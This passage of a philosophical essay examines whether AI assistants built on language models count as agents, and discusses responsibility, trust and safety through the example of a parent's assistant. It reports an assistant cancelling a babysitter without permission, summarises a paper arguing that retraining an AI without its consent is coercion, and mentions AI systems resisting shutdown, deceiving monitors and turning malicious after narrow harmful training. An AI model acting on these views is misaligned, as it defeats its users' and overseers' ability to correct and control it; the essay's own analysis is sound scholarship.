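Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a stricter version of minimal agency. An agent must produce itself through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and start and sustain its own interactions with the world. They find that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, and they call ChatGPT "a library-that-talks". Their verdict depends partly on whether we are judging the network or an assistant built on it. They say that a language model's activity doesn't directly affect the model itself, which is true of the network but not of an assistant that writes notes and later acts on them. But even that assistant doesn't keep itself in existence as a bacterium does. If agency requires self-maintenance, the assistant isn't an agent, however coherent it is.

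Perrier and Bennett have a different reason for doubt. They argue that before we call something an agent, we must be able to pick it out, follow it through a session, find it again in the next one, and describe it without contradiction. Systems built on language models do badly at all of this because they keep no state, vary at random, react to small changes of wording, and receive information about the world only as text. Perrier and Bennett don't oppose using such systems, but they want developers to measure these properties before, during and after deployment instead of assuming that they have built a normal agent.

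Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, think it more useful to ask how much agency a system has, and of what sort. They list seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on a reef has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner. The list doesn't include unity. They say that chatbots "lack a unified self", but they don't think this stops AI systems from being agents, so they reject the strong claim.

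*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes systems that merely run by themselves, such as a laboratory that designs and performs its own experiments, from agents, whose actions trace back to what they have experienced and learned as individuals. The network behind an AI assistant is trained before a parent starts using it, but an assistant that has spent a year adjusting to her has the beginnings of an individual history.

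### Responsibility

Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier gives a different reason for looking to the human. The user writes the prompts and judges the results, so van Lier treats the user and the model as one collaborative agent with the human in charge. This account fits someone who checks every draft of a letter, but it doesn't fit the parent very well, since she was in a meeting when the assistant cancelled the babysitter.

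Chai and Railton suggest holding AI agents accountable much as we do companies. A company has no unified psyche, but it can follow or break rules and respond to incentives, and a court can fine it or break it up. For an AI system, we would have to decide what to penalise. A conversation may be over before anyone complains, and a character owns nothing with which to pay a fine. Retraining the network would change the assistant for everybody because of what it did to one family. A law could require each assistant to have its own registered memory and funds, which would give courts something to penalise. The law would then be supplying the unity, as Perrier and Bennett say it does for corporations.

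*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that future AI systems could be responsible in a fuller sense if changes to them grow out of the character they already have. According to the paper, developers who overwrite that character without the system's consent manipulate it and undermine its free agency. Korsgaard might agree, since she cares how people come by their motives, but Frankfurt wouldn't. The requirement is awkward because developers normally correct a faulty system by retraining it, yet the system could be responsible for its faults only if nobody could retrain it without its agreement. We accept something like this for human beings, but we have much longer experience of what they are like than we have with AI systems.

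### Trust

The assistant's promise never to cancel anything without asking is useful to the parent only if whatever made the promise on Monday controls what the assistant does on Thursday. If the rule governs 99 of every 100 steps and lapses are independent, the assistant will complete a 100-step job without breaking the rule only about 37% of the time. It may still describe its principles well throughout the job. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* warns about systems that "convincingly self-narrate while failing to bind their constraints in action".

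However, we often rely on people without knowing anything about their personal promises. A customer trusts a pharmacist she has never met because pharmacists behave in much the same way everywhere. If the Assistant is a stable character, the parent can rely on it in the same way, even if no copy of it remembers her.

Users can sometimes push a language model out of its usual character mid-conversation, whereas a pharmacist stays the same person however cleverly a customer phrases a request. Beckmann and Butlin cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that an internal marker of whether the model treats a claim as true changes with the character too. If this holds up, checking that a model "believes" a claim in one character wouldn't show that it will treat the claim as true in the next.

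The parent could more easily set her calendar so that nobody can cancel anything without her approval. The arrangement is then reliable whatever the assistant's aims are, much as the Russian nobleman's contract was meant to hold whatever he came to think. But she has to foresee what needs locking. If she locks only the calendar, the assistant might still text the babysitter not to come.

### Safety

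Shea points out that a system that undoes its own work achieves less, and this applies to harmful goals too. The industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues foresee can be terrible, but no system is trying to stop people from cleaning them up. If we don't know whether a system's aims are good, we have some reason to prefer one that can't pursue them for long.

Chai and Railton argue, on the other side, that a system that simply adopts its user's aims is only as safe as its worst user. Children begin to resist requests they see as harmful or unfair at about three or four, and Chai and Railton think AI agents will likewise need some judgment and self-control, guided by basic ethical principles. Such self-control requires unity, since a principle that gives way whenever someone rephrases the request protects nobody. But the firmness that lets a system refuse a criminal would also let it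 refuse its developers. Chai and Railton acknowledge that a system that forms its own plans may try to prevent people from turning it off, deceive those who monitor it, or quietly gather resources.

Unity of character can spread a fault as well as contain one. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model that researchers trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. Afterwards it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as proposing Hitler as a dinner guest. A more fragmented system might only have learned to give bad coding advice. But a fault in one part of the character may also be easier to find, and researchers have suppressed this kind of malicious behavior by weakening a single direction in the network.

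Chai and Railton hope that AI agents would help to keep one another in check, since a dominant system would threaten the goals of other AI agents as much as those of people. This assumes many agents with separate aims. If most of the world's assistants are copies of a few characters, a fault in one character will appear in all its copies, and the copies may have no reason to oppose each other. Disunity between systems therefore looks safer, whatever we think about unity within one. For similar reasons, it may be safer to build a single system from parts that check one another, along the lines of Ngo's coalitions.

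The parent needs an assistant that is steadfast about some things and not others. It should keep to the rule about asking her, however clever the arguments against it in a message, and drop any plan the moment she tells it to stop. These demands are compatible. The fourth creature holds to its schedule but gives it up for a predator, and an assistant could treat her word as the same kind of reason. But it would have to give her word that weight even when doing so sets back its other aims, and a more unified system would be better at noticing that conflict.
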